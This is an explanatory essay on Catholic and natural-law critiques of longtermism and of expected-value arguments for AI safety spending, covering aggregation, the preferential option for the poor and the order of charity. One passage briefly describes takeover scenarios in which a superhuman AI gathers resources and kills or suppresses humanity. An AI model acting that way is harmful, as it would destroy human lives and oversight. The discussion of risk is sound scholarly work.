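# Religious critiques of longtermism and of expected-value reasoning about AI risk

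## What do longtermists claim, and what do religious critics object to?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many rank advanced AI at or near the top. Natural law, Catholic social teaching and the Jewish and Christian study of hard cases all contain material that counts against parts of this reasoning. Most of that material does not mention longtermism, so it is important to distinguish objections made by religious authors from other people's applications of what those authors wrote on other subjects.

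Longtermism comes in a weaker and a stronger form. In a November 2021 edit to the online post *‘Longtermism’*, the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority", and strong longtermism as the view that it is "the key moral priority". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use the weaker wording in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. Somebody who holds the weaker view may only want governments to spend more on pandemic defence and AI safety, whereas strong longtermists think that far-future effects settle our largest decisions.

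In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the strong view precisely and defend two separate claims about the most important decisions people face today. The claim about value is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (which they take to start about a century from now), and does much more good there than in the near future. The claim about duty is that we *ought* to choose such an option. Several of the religious objections are only to the claim about duty.

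### The argument in numbers

The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people, with nothing gained otherwise, has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 lives. Insurers use this method every day, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the far future. Longtermism is a view about what matters, and someone could hold it while distrusting expected-value calculations. An objection to one may therefore not apply to the other.

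In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) illustrates the utilitarian's calculation with round figures. If humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, there will be 10⁷ successive generations of 10¹⁰ people, or 10¹⁷ people in total. If a measure makes this future more likely, and extinction this century less likely, by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸), its expected value is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁷ = 10⁹ lives, the same as saving a billion people for certain. Riedener then gives different reasons for preventing extinction, taken from Thomas Aquinas.

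Other estimates of the future population are lower or much higher. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ people. On the lowest, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the same cut in risk is worth a million lives. The highest allows for settling space and for conscious computer programs. Even a very small credence in such scenarios makes the expected population enormous, because the largest scenario contributes most of the total. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people.

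### Which premises do the work

Change one assumption at a time in Riedener's example and the billion lives often disappear.

The argument depends on aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people into one total. The measure gives each of the 10¹⁷ people an extra chance of one in a hundred million of ever living, so each stands to gain little, but the total is large. Anyone who denies that countless tiny benefits can outweigh a great benefit to one person will reject the argument at this step. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton in the Second World War who is deciding whether to fight. The expected benefit to any particular other person is tiny, yet there may well be a duty to fight. This reply is fair but limited. They concede in a note that their examples do not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people, which a choice between the far future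 and the sick of today may require.

The argument also requires impartiality across time. If goods matter just 0.01% less for each year they are delayed, the 10¹⁷ future people count for about as much as 10¹² people today, and the billion lives become equivalent to ten thousand. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate defeats their argument, but they note that hardly any moral philosopher thinks a person's welfare matters less merely because of when it occurs.

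Then there is the value of creating people. Almost all of the 10¹⁷ do not exist, and if humanity dies out they never will. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so their absence wrongs nobody. Counting only the 10 billion alive when the catastrophe strikes, the cut in risk is worth 100 lives. (A larger cut would be worth more, which is why some people argue for AI safety from the living alone.)

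The last assumption in the calculation is that tiny probabilities should be taken at face value. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They regard this assumption as one of the most plausible places for their case to fail. They tentatively stay with expected value because the known alternatives also have strange consequences.

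Longtermists need a further step to get from the best outcome to the right act, and they take it in more than one way. Greaves and MacAskill say that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, our own sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious side-constraint stands in the way. A side-constraint is a moral rule, such as the rule against torture, that limits what one may do for the sake of good results. They add that their argument does not justify atrocities. Riedener, who rejects strong longtermism on non-religious grounds, states the step much more harshly in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of the Oxford volume: the reasons to help vast numbers of future people trump promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm. A critic who accuses longtermists of licensing murder can point to this harsher version, but to extend the charge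 to Greaves and MacAskill, the critic would have to show that their exception for side-constraints fails when the stakes are high enough.

### How the argument reached AI

Greaves and MacAskill treat AI as one of their main cases and have two kinds of catastrophe in mind. In one, a system far more capable than any human gathers resources for its own aims and kills or permanently suppresses humanity. In the other, an authoritarian government builds such a system before its rivals do and uses it to make its rule last as long as civilisation.

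Experts surveyed tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. Greaves and MacAskill assume only 0.1% for the coming century, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert one in a hundred of those catastrophes, an absolute reduction in risk of one in 100,000. Each $100 would then save an expected trillion lives on their highest population estimate and 100 lives on their lowest. Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, their benchmark for doing good now, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

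They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports these inputs, and they show how the answer could flip. If the risk is 0.001%, the billion dollars removes only 0.001% of it, and the lowest population estimate is used, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets do. They judge that combination unreasonable, but they have no measurements to rule it out. When they wrote, the one major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent heavily on the far future.

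AI changes the argument in two respects. First, a chance of one in 100,000 for a whole society is small but not absurd, since people wear seat belts against smaller risks. For a single donor of $10,000, the same rate gives a chance of one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about that case. Second, in their takeover scenarios a large population exists afterwards either way, perhaps made up mostly of AIs, so the question becomes how well those lives go. Person-affecting objections are then much weaker. But if AI ends all conscious life, the argument again depends on the value of creating people.

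Even defenders of longtermism have narrowed the argument. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and choices, rather than every decision.

### The traditions behind the objections

The natural law tradition, which Aquinas shaped in the thirteenth century, derives moral norms from the goods and ends proper to human nature. According to Riedener, Aquinas holds that God governs the universe by reason and that people can read part of this plan in their natural inclinations. People incline to preserve themselves, as all things do, to mate and raise their young, as other animals do, and, as rational creatures, to know the truth about God. The moral law directs people towards these ends, and an act can be wrong because it turns against one of them, whatever its other effects.

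In the second half of the twentieth century, Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle rebuilt this theory into what is called new natural law theory. It starts from a list of basic goods, each worth pursuing for its own sake. Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) lists seven: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. None of them can be reduced to another or to something they share, such as pleasure. They are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks one as more, less or equally valuable. The theory also forbids choosing directly against a basic good to get more good elsewhere. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle developed these ideas against utilitarianism, well before longtermism had a name.

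Catholic social teaching is what popes and church councils have taught about society, the economy and politics since Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), on capital and labour. Its principles include the common good, solidarity and the preferential option for the poor, the principle that the needs of the poor and vulnerable have first claim on personal and public choices. Much of it appears in encyclicals, letters in which a pope teaches the church, and often the wider world, about faith or morals. An encyclical carries great weight for Catholics, though less than a solemn definition of doctrine, and its practical judgements bind less firmly than its principles.

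The encyclical most directly about AI is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. He addresses it to Catholics, other Christians and all people of goodwill. For readers outside the Catholic Church, its force depends only on its arguments.

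The encyclical can be used against longtermism only by inference. Leo denies that the common good is a sum of individual benefits, but he is criticizing the selfish pursuit of one's own progress, not the adding up of everybody's welfare. He also warns of "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable, but he aims that warning at transhumanism and posthumanism, which hope to surpass the human condition through technology. Elsewhere he complains that politicians lack a long-term perspective and asks that decisions about AI take future generations into account.

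In one passage that does bear on the arithmetic, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. If that is also true of future systems, conscious programs drop out of the population estimates, and a future inhabited only by AIs contains nobody to benefit. The calculation would still favor AI safety, because even the Earth-bound estimate of 10¹⁴ people gave 100 lives per $100.

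### Where each objection strikes

Religious critics object most to aggregation, the adding up of value across people. If human goods have no common measure, there is no single quantity of value to add up. If each person's dignity limits what anyone may weigh, multiplying the number of people does not add weight. The preferential option for the poor conflicts with both aggregation and impartiality across time, since it gives people in need now a claim that larger numbers later do not automatically cancel. The order of charity, the teaching that we owe love to everyone but more strongly to those close to us, conflicts only with impartiality.

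Intergenerational solidarity is the duty to hand on shared goods because we received them from others. This duty concerns whoever comes after us, so it does not depend on whether creating more people is good. Prudence, Aquinas's virtue of judging well in particular circumstances, weighs against taking tiny probabilities at face value, and so against expected-value reasoning, whether the lives at stake are near or far. Absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on killing the innocent, imply that an act with the best outcome may still be wrong. Many rulings in casuistry, the comparison of hard cases, imply the same about whether a group may give up one member to save the rest.

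Two familiar complaints don't fit this scheme well because they are about the movement and its members, not its premises. Some critics cite the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as evidence of what expected-value thinking does to people who live by it. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism. Other critics call longtermism a secular religion. Neither complaint shows that the premises are false, since their truth doesn't depend on who believes them.

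Few religious writings address longtermism directly. *Essays on Longtermism* lists contributors from philosophy, economics, psychology, law, political science, mathematics and private industry, but does not mention theology. Secular philosophers have tested many of the same premises, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, lists studies of longtermism that assume person-affecting views, risk aversion or limits on aggregation. Some of the best-known complaints are also secular. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach object that money spent on speculative future threats cannot treat today's diseases, and that talk of distant dangers suits billionaires who want regulators to overlook present ones. A Catholic or Jewish critic can agree with these complaints without drawing on either tradition.

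## Can the number of future people outweigh the needs of the poor today?

A Catholic who shares the concern about neglected diseases raised in the Carnegie Council essay can appeal to the preferential option for the poor. If the needs of the poor come first regardless of how many other people are affected, they come before the needs of 10¹⁷ possible people. The bishops, popes and theologians who shaped the principle had hunger, wages and oppression in mind. They did not write about longtermism, so any use of the principle against longtermists is an inference.

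### From Medellín to *Dilexi te*

In the encyclopedia entry *Option for the Poor*, Surlis traces the principle to Medellín, Colombia, where the Latin American bishops committed themselves to the cause of the poor in 1968. In 1971 Paul VI wrote that the gospel teaches a "preferential respect" for the poor, and that the more fortunate should give up some of their rights to share more generously. The phrase "preferential option for the poor" became official in 1979 at Puebla, Mexico, when the Latin American bishops included it in their final document, *Evangelization in the Present and the Future of Latin America*. They also declared a preferential option for the young, so they cannot have meant that preferring one group excludes all others.

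Bishops in richer countries made the wording more exact. The Canadian bishops wrote that the needs of the poor take priority over the wants of the rich, and the American bishops wrote in 1986 that the greatest needs require the greatest response. John Paul II (1987) included the principle in his encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, calling it "a special form of primacy in the exercise of Christian charity". He applied it to governments as well as individuals, writing that national leaders and the heads of international bodies should give precedence to growing poverty.

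The fullest recent statement comes from Leo XIV (2025), in *Dilexi te*, an apostolic exhortation (a papal document of less weight than an encyclical) that Francis had begun in the last months of his life. Leo insists that God's preference for the poor never means exclusivity or discrimination towards others, and that everyone must respect the dignity of every person "today, not tomorrow". He aims that line at theories on which the poor must wait for market forces to help them, not at longtermism. Under those theories, the poor are at least supposed to benefit eventually, whereas a longtermist who moves money away from them may be asking them to go without so that other people can benefit. Leo evidently saw no contradiction between his concern for the poor and concern for future generations, since seven months later, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, he asked that decisions about AI take future generations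 into account.

Another passage of *Dilexi te* comes closer to an argument that longtermists use. Leo XIV complains that some Christians would rather minister to the rich and influential than waste time on the poor, because they think real solutions will come with the help of the elite. People who try to influence a few AI companies and governments reason in a similar way. They can reply that a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, so anyone who wants to make those systems safer has to deal with those companies.

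### Why the poor come first

How well the principle stands up to large numbers depends on why the poor have priority, and Catholic theologians disagree about that.

In *Proper and Improper Partiality and the Preferential Option for the Poor*, Stephen Pope (1993) treats this option as a principle of distributive justice. He argues that concern should be proportional to need, which includes vulnerability and powerlessness as well as lack of money. Other things being equal, he says, Christians should help the poor first because the poor are less able to provide for themselves. He denies that poor people are worth more than others, and cites Aquinas's rule that a judge may not favour a poor litigant.

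On this account, a longtermist has to show that future people are in need, not just that there could be many of them. People who are never born are not in need. The people whom the catastrophe kills do need protection, and so would the subjects of a permanent worldwide tyranny, who might be very numerous. But almost all of the billion lives in Riedener's example are those of people who would otherwise never have lived.

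Vigil (2004), in *La opción por los pobres es opción por la justicia*, thinks that need is the wrong basis for the option for the poor. He argues that God loves everyone equally but takes sides against injustice. The option is therefore for the victims of injustice, whether or not they are short of money. It is also exclusive, since anyone who is only "preferentially" for justice is also, to a lesser degree, for injustice. When poverty is nobody's fault, Vigil allows a "preferential love" that starts with the poor and then extends to the rich, but he considers this an order of priority in charity, not an option.

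Vigil does not discuss future people, and his view has mixed implications for them. A child with malaria comes under the option for the poor only if some injustice, such as a government plundering the health budget, left the child exposed. People killed by an asteroid would not be victims of injustice, but a company that recklessly built a dangerous AI would wrong everyone it killed, rich or poor, in this century or a later one. So today's poor get no automatic priority over later victims of injustice. It is hard to see how anyone could wrong people who never come to exist, so the option may not cover them.

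A third basis is Christ's identification with the poor. In Matthew's account of the last judgement, Christ says that whatever people did to the least of his brothers and sisters, they did to him. In *The Option for the Poor Arises from Faith in Christ*, Gutiérrez (2009) concludes that the deepest meaning of commitment to the poor is an encounter with Christ. He holds that Christian love excludes nobody but gives priority to "the least ones of history". Leo XIV likewise calls the poor the very flesh of Christ rather than a sociological category. Vigil criticises Gutiérrez as a clear example of a liberation theologian who has softened the option for the poor by basing it on God's freely given love rather than on justice.

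This religious basis is the hardest to overcome with numbers, because a hungry man's claim does not come from his share of a total. It is also the one that a non-Christian has least reason to accept. And it favours the living in a way that the other two don't, since people can feed and visit the hungry of today but not those of the year 3000. (Whether distance by itself weakens a duty is a separate question.)

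### What the arithmetic does to present needs

If every possible future person counts as much as someone alive now, then in Riedener's example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth as much as saving 10 billion lives, the number of people alive at any one time. A programme for the poor cannot save more people than are alive, so a slightly larger cut in the risk outweighs any such programme, however cheap or urgent.

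Greaves and MacAskill's figures make AI safety work 4,000 times as effective as bednets, even on their lowest population estimate. In a 2018 survey, effective altruist leaders gave far-future work a much smaller advantage, rating it about 33 times as effective as poverty work. The survey recorded their opinions that year and does not show how the movement divided its money.

Kaspersen and Wallach, in the Carnegie Council essay, describe how far longtermism has moved from effective altruism's origins. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired the movement, argued that it is immoral to spend money on luxuries when it could relieve suffering. By the same logic, they write, a longtermist would have to call it immoral to relieve suffering now when the money could shape the future. Greaves and MacAskill do not go that far, because the duty they propose applies only when our own sacrifice is comparatively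 minor. But that condition limits only the donor's sacrifice and does not protect the person who would have received the bednet.

### One budget, three readings

The word "preferential" might mean a strict ranking, an extra weight or a tie-breaker, and the choice matters a great deal when deciding how to spend money. A government with $100 million could save 25,000 people with bednets, at $4,000 a life. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending the same sum on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, which is worth 100 million lives in expectation if 10¹⁴ people may yet live.

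A strict ranking requires spending the whole sum on bednets, this year and every year that anyone lacks the means to survive, and the 100 million expected lives make no difference. But the same ranking would also forbid the government to pay for universities or museums while anyone was starving.

If the option is a weight, each poor person's life counts several times over, but the weight must exceed 4,000 to change the decision. With 10²⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate, it must exceed 40 trillion. Whatever weight a critic chooses, a large enough population defeats it. (Against the leaders' ratio of 33, a weight of 34 would do.)

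The critic has a stronger argument in asking what the weight applies to. If concern is proportional to need, and people who never exist have no needs, then a programme to prevent extinction gets credit only for saving the people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck. With 10 billion people alive, lowering the risk by one in a million would save 10,000 lives in expectation, so bednets are the better choice even without special weight for the poor.

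If the option is only a tie-breaker, it changes nothing here, because 100 million is far more than 25,000, and AI safety gets the whole sum. It would matter only if two choices were otherwise equal, such as two equally promising AI safety projects, one of which also protected hospitals in poor countries from cyberattack.

The sources treat the needs of the poor as more than a tie-breaker. Stephen Pope does say "other things being equal", but he also includes need among the criteria of justice, so it counts before any tie arises. John Paul II speaks of primacy and precedence. Most of these texts don't support a strict ranking, however. The Canadian bishops rank needs above wants, which doesn't settle what to do when urgent needs compete. The American bishops' rule, that greater needs require a greater response, is closer to a weighting than a ranking.

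Near its start, *Dilexi te* also retells the story of a woman who pours costly oil on Jesus's head. His disciples object that she could have sold it and given the money to the poor, but Jesus defends her. Leo XIV reads the oil as comfort for a man about to suffer, so the story does not excuse luxury in general. It still fits badly with a strict ranking in which all spare money must go to the poor first.

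### A Catholic ranking that puts future generations last

*Catholic Social Thought's Order of Charity and Balancing Clashing Sustainable Development Goals* (2025), an article in the journal *Oikonomia*, defends a strict order of priority for deciding whether scarce development money should go to poverty relief or to limiting climate change. A finance minister in a poor country may have to choose between health subsidies and a sea wall. The article puts the marginalised first, the general population second, and future generations third, together with care for the earth. It doesn't mention AI, extinction or longtermism.

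The argument for putting the marginalised first rests partly on the idea that the duty to help grows with the recipient's need. In Christian tradition, life-and-death need overrides all other claims, even property rights, so a starving person may use what belongs to another. The right to life also comes before rights such as education or work, because people must be alive to exercise them. On this view, once the worst-off have enough, society should extend its responsibility to everyone else now living, and then to future generations.

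The author responds to the objection that limiting climate change also helps the poor by arguing that an additional dollar helps them more, and sooner, if it is spent on poverty relief. Efforts against climate change also need a critical mass of nations to work. Something similar may hold for AI, since one country's restraint achieves little if others carry on. But the author gives no figures for how much good a dollar does in either case, and qualifies the comparison as holding "at this time".

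The reasoning is much stronger against universities and power grids than against measures to prevent extinction. It gives priority to life-and-death needs, and a catastrophe that killed everybody would create such needs on the largest possible scale. The right to life doesn't justify favoring people alive now over people who might be killed in 80 years. To support that preference, the author relies on other Catholic principles, including integral human development and subsidiarity (the rule that higher bodies should leave to lower ones what the lower ones can do themselves). Neither principle obviously ranks one generation's survival above another's.

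The order also assumes that the later claims can wait. A government can build a school after it has fed the hungry, but it can't meet any later claims if humanity dies out first. The wait could also be endless, because the minimum that a society owes its members rises as it grows richer. The author mentions that Finland treats broadband access as a legal right. A fixed minimum, such as enough food and basic medicine, would avoid this difficulty, but the article leaves it to statisticians to decide where the minimum lies.

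*Catholic Social Thought's Order of Charity* concedes that societies can and do meet all three sets of claims at once. Its ranking applies at the margin, where money spent on one purpose is unavailable for another. Read this way, the paper gives a good reason not to cut emergency aid to pay for distant benefits, but a poor reason to leave AI safety unfunded until poverty ends.

### Replies on behalf of future people

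Longtermists can also try to use the preferential option for the poor to support their own view, by arguing that future people may be the poorest of all. Future people cannot vote, bargain or protest, and Stephen Pope counts powerlessness as a form of need. John Paul II's list of those whom the option must embrace ends with people "without hope of a better future", though he plainly means people already living.

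Gutiérrez says the aim is to help the voiceless find a voice of their own, and to be the "voice of the voiceless" only in extreme urgency or for a short time. People in the distant future can never find that voice in time to correct those who speak for them today. This is a good reason to distrust anyone with detailed views about what they would want, but a weak reason to doubt that they would rather not live under a tyranny or die in a disaster.

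The word "poorest" is harder to apply to these future people. The expected-value argument counts the 10¹⁷ lives as a great good because it assumes that they go well, and people whose lives go well are mostly not poor. A longtermist who appeals to the option for the poor has to focus instead on future people who would be miserable, such as the survivors of a ruined society. Their suffering is a serious concern, but it's a different one from making sure that a very large number of people exist.

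Another reply is that catastrophes hurt the poor first. Leo XIV quotes Francis as saying that the decay of the environment and of society falls on the most vulnerable. This point applies best to disasters that some people survive, since extinction would kill everyone. But reducing the risk of extinction can still save more poor people in expectation than bednets would. If the risk from AI is 1%, the bottom of the range that surveyed experts tended to give, and the $100 million removes the same share of it as before, the money saves an expected 100,000 of the people alive at the time. If more than a quarter of them are poor, that is more poor people than bednets would save, and even a strict ranking favours AI safety. With Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, bednets would save more poor people. The disagreement may therefore depend less on theology than on two uncertain numbers, the size of the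 risk and how much of it money can remove.

Effective altruists also point out that they pay for global health and use bednets as their benchmark for doing good now. That is a fair answer to the charge that the movement ignores the poor, but it doesn't settle where the next dollar should go. The *Oikonomia* paper notes that splitting a budget doesn't remove the conflict, because the money spent elsewhere would have helped some destitute person.

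But the same is true of every dollar spent on a second car. Paul VI addressed his demand to the more fortunate, and the Canadian bishops put the needs of the poor before the wants of the rich. By that standard, a government does wrong if it takes money for AI safety from its malaria budget, but may not if it raises the money by taxing luxuries. Someone who holds to the strict ranking will answer that the tax revenue should also have gone to bednets.

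## Should we care more for people near to us than for people in the far future?

Unlike the preferential option, which gives strangers a claim on us because they are poor, the order of charity gives people a claim because they are close to us. A mother, for example, owes her own son things she does not owe a boy in another country. If that order applies to distance in time as well as space, longtermists are wrong to count a person born in a million years as equal to one alive today. Augustine and Aquinas, the main authorities for the doctrine, never discussed that question, so the objection extends what they wrote about other matters.

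### Who comes first in Augustine and Aquinas

In the first book of *On Christian Doctrine*, written around 396, Augustine comes close to impartiality. He says that we should love all people equally but, since nobody can help everybody, pay special regard to those whom "the accidents of time, or place, or circumstance" bring closer to us. He compares this to the choice facing someone who has something to spare and can give it to only one of two people, who are equally needy and equally close to the giver. The giver can do nothing fairer than draw lots. Augustine treats closeness as a lot that chance has already drawn, which decides whom we help but doesn't make that person worth more.

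Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that we should love those closer to us more, and he calls it unreasonable to hold that only the help we give should differ. We should love God first, then our own soul, then our neighbour, whose salvation matters more than our own body. Among neighbours, we should wish the greater good to the holier person but love our own relatives more intensely. The order also depends on the kind of good at stake, with relatives coming first in matters of nature, fellow citizens in civic affairs and fellow soldiers in war.

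For Aquinas, need can outweigh closeness. He writes that one ought to help a stranger in extreme necessity before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needier, he says, no general rule can decide between them, and a prudent person has to judge. He also calls the good of many more godlike than the good of one. On almsgiving, he says that someone much holier and needier, or more useful to the community, may come before a relative, especially a distant relative who is not in great need. These passages give no numerical weights, so anyone who puts a figure on the order of charity goes beyond Aquinas.

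### Vance, Francis and the Good Samaritan

J.D. Vance, the American vice-president and a Catholic convert, brought the doctrine into politics in January 2025 when he defended the government's immigration crackdown. Newsday reported that he told Fox News that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and "after that" can turn to the rest of the world. When critics objected, he told them to google "ordo amoris", the Latin name for the order of love. According to Catholic World Report's *What is the ‘ordo amoris’?* (2025), he also said that putting fellow citizens first doesn't mean hating people from abroad.

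Michigan Public (2025) reported that Francis appeared to be replying to Vance in his *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States* (2025), though the letter doesn't name Vance. "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests", Francis wrote. He told Christians to look for the true *ordo amoris* in the parable of the Good Samaritan and in a love that builds a fraternity open to all. The future Leo XIV, then a cardinal, took the same side. He reposted the headline of an essay saying that Jesus doesn't ask us to rank our love for others (NDTV, *JD Vance Is Wrong*).

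That headline is hard to reconcile with Aquinas, who wrote at length about whom we should love more. *From the Editor's Desk* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Theological Studies*, reports that some Catholics defended Vance while others accused him of ignoring the urgency of our neighbours' needs. It quotes Stephen Pope, who said that no true Catholic ethic pushes masses of suffering people to the edge of moral concern. A later article in *The Catholic Herald* (2026) defended partiality and asked whether Francis could have meant to deny that we love different people in different ways.

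Vance was right that the tradition contains an order and that parents owe their own children more. His mistake was to say "after that", which implies that strangers must wait until everyone closer has enough. For Aquinas, a stranger in extreme need does not have to wait. Francis's letter corrects the mistake, but offers little guidance to somebody whose father and distant neighbour are in equal need.

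The parable doesn't settle that either. The Samaritan helps a man of another people, but the man is lying beside the road he is travelling, so by Augustine's test, place has brought the two together. The story removes nationality as an excuse for walking past, but its implications for people nobody now alive will ever meet are much less clear. Vance and Francis were arguing about migrants, and neither mentioned future generations or AI.

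### Is distance in time like distance in space?

Distance in space or time doesn't seem to matter in itself. Riedener imagines that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, the freeze puts it a thousand years away, but you have no less reason to buy a present. If distance in time weakens a duty, it must do so through something that usually comes with it, such as a weaker relationship.

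A stranger abroad, unlike someone in the far future, has needs now and can ask for help. He may also have grown the coffee you drank this morning. Riedener points out that, through trade, very many living strangers have benefited us and we have harmed very many too, so gratitude and compensation tie us more strongly to contemporaries than to people in the far future. The accidents Augustine had in mind can never bring us face to face with somebody born in the year 3000.

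But Augustine favoured people near to us because a gift could go to only one of two people who lacked it. Protection does not always require such a choice. A government that stops a company from releasing a lethal AI system protects its own citizens, foreigners and everyone's great-grandchildren in the same act. The order of charity becomes relevant when the protection uses up something that people alive now need.

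### How far can kinship discount the future?

Economists use the "rate of pure time preference", written δ, for the rate at which they discount people's welfare just because it comes later. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers whether family ties could justify a rate above zero. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the tie weakens with each step. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also count special duties among the reasons for concern to shrink over time. These arguments are secular, but they resemble the order of charity closely enough for a Catholic to borrow them.

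Impartialists usually reply that when people are born doesn't affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are. Mogensen answers that partiality doesn't depend on denying this. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone else should care about her most.

A harder problem is that most future people will not be your descendants. A childless Norwegian is no more closely related to Bangladeshis alive today than to those alive in 2300, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer one group to the other. Mogensen responds by asking what all living people have reason to do together. Suppose two strangers each have a child who is drowning, a third person is drowning nearby, and the two parents can save exactly two people by acting together. Neither parent has a personal reason to prefer the other's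 child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, the living as a group are the parents of the next generation. Mogensen thinks this viewpoint suits problems that need international coordination, and he counts risks from AI among them. He leaves open whether "the world community" can have reasons at all.

A simple discount shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that all generations are the same size and each counts 0.8 as much as the one before. If the living count as 1, all later generations together count as 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to at most 4. The living and everyone after them therefore count as no more than five generations, however long humanity lasts. In Riedener's example of 10 million generations of 10 billion people each, cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 500 lives instead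 of a billion.

But a constant discount soon gives absurd weights. By the hundredth generation, saving one person alive now would outweigh saving more than four billion people. Mogensen agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that kinship can't justify this. We owe our kin extra concern on top of what we owe any stranger, and only the extra concern disappears as the tie weakens, so we should never count our descendants for less than strangers alive today. Discounting at 1.5% a year, the rate the economist William Nordhaus used, would make people 500 years from now count 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Accepting that would mean valuing one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests the weight should never drop below about 1/500.

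With that floor, the discount of 0.8 stops after 27 generations, and nearly all of Riedener's 10 million generations count at 1/500. The same cut in risk is then worth about two million lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate and their other assumptions, spending the $100 million on AI safety would save the equivalent of about 200,000 lives, against 25,000 for bednets. With the constant discount and no floor, the future would be worth five generations of 10 billion people, which would still give 50,000. So partiality removes most of AI safety's astronomical advantage but leaves it ahead of bednets, provided that one accepts Greaves and MacAskill's guesses about the risk and counts people who are never born as a loss. Riedener similarly concludes that if we could affect a quadrillion unrelated strangers, that would still seem more pressing than almost anything else.

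Mogensen also distinguishes the partiality we may show from the partiality we must show. Parents may buy their child an expensive present when a cheaper one would do and the difference could help children in extreme poverty, but they don't have to. He thinks we are required to show much less partiality than we are permitted to show. If so, donors usually do nothing wrong whether they support AI safety for the sake of distant generations or prefer to help living people. The permission to prefer living people is a problem for strong longtermists' claim that we have a duty to prioritize the far future.

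Riedener looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. One is authenticity, since the goods in far-future lives may be so unlike ours that promoting them would be like praising a soup you cannot taste. Another is meaning. A sperm donor who fathers a happy child has contributed to a good life, but the mother who raises her can see far more of herself in that life, and longtermists are in the donor's position. These reasons have some force against spending money to make the year 1,000,000 more wonderful, but less against preventing a massacre or a permanent tyranny, because we understand well why those are bad.

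### Can Christian love reach people who do not yet exist?

The Catholic priest and theologian Piotr Wygnański starts from the same weak ties but objects instead that longtermist arguments don't move people to act. He doesn't deny that future people matter, and he thinks most people already accept a moderate form of longtermism.

Wygnański says in *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future* that to make a sacrifice for a distant good, you must accept a moral standard that requires it, see a useful way to act, and feel motivated to do so. British members of parliament met all three conditions in the 1850s when they dealt with the filthy Thames. They acted mainly for themselves, because the river ran past their own building and they feared disease, but later generations benefited too.

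People threatened by an AI catastrophe in 2200 can't provide such a motive. Wygnański observes that earlier extensions of moral concern relied on visible suffering. Campaigners could point to slavery, and animal activists can show footage from farms, but nobody can film future victims. He thinks more philosophy won't help, because the difficulty is getting people to act on their judgements. A friend in effective altruism admitted to him that the movement's well-educated, graph-loving members mostly win over people like themselves.

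Wygnański finds an alternative in the early writings of Joseph Ratzinger, later Benedict XVI. Ratzinger compared a perfect future society to the fruit of Tantalus, the figure in Greek myth whose food drew back whenever he reached for it, because each generation works for that society but none lives in it. He thought eternity could enter the present, since God already reigns wherever people do his will. On this view, Christ also joins people across the centuries in one body, so a Christian can regard people not yet born as fellow members now. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, Wygnański adds that Catholics already feel a real communion with people who died long ago, and asks why they could not feel it with people who will live long after them. He compares this love to a parent's desire for a child who doesn't exist yet.

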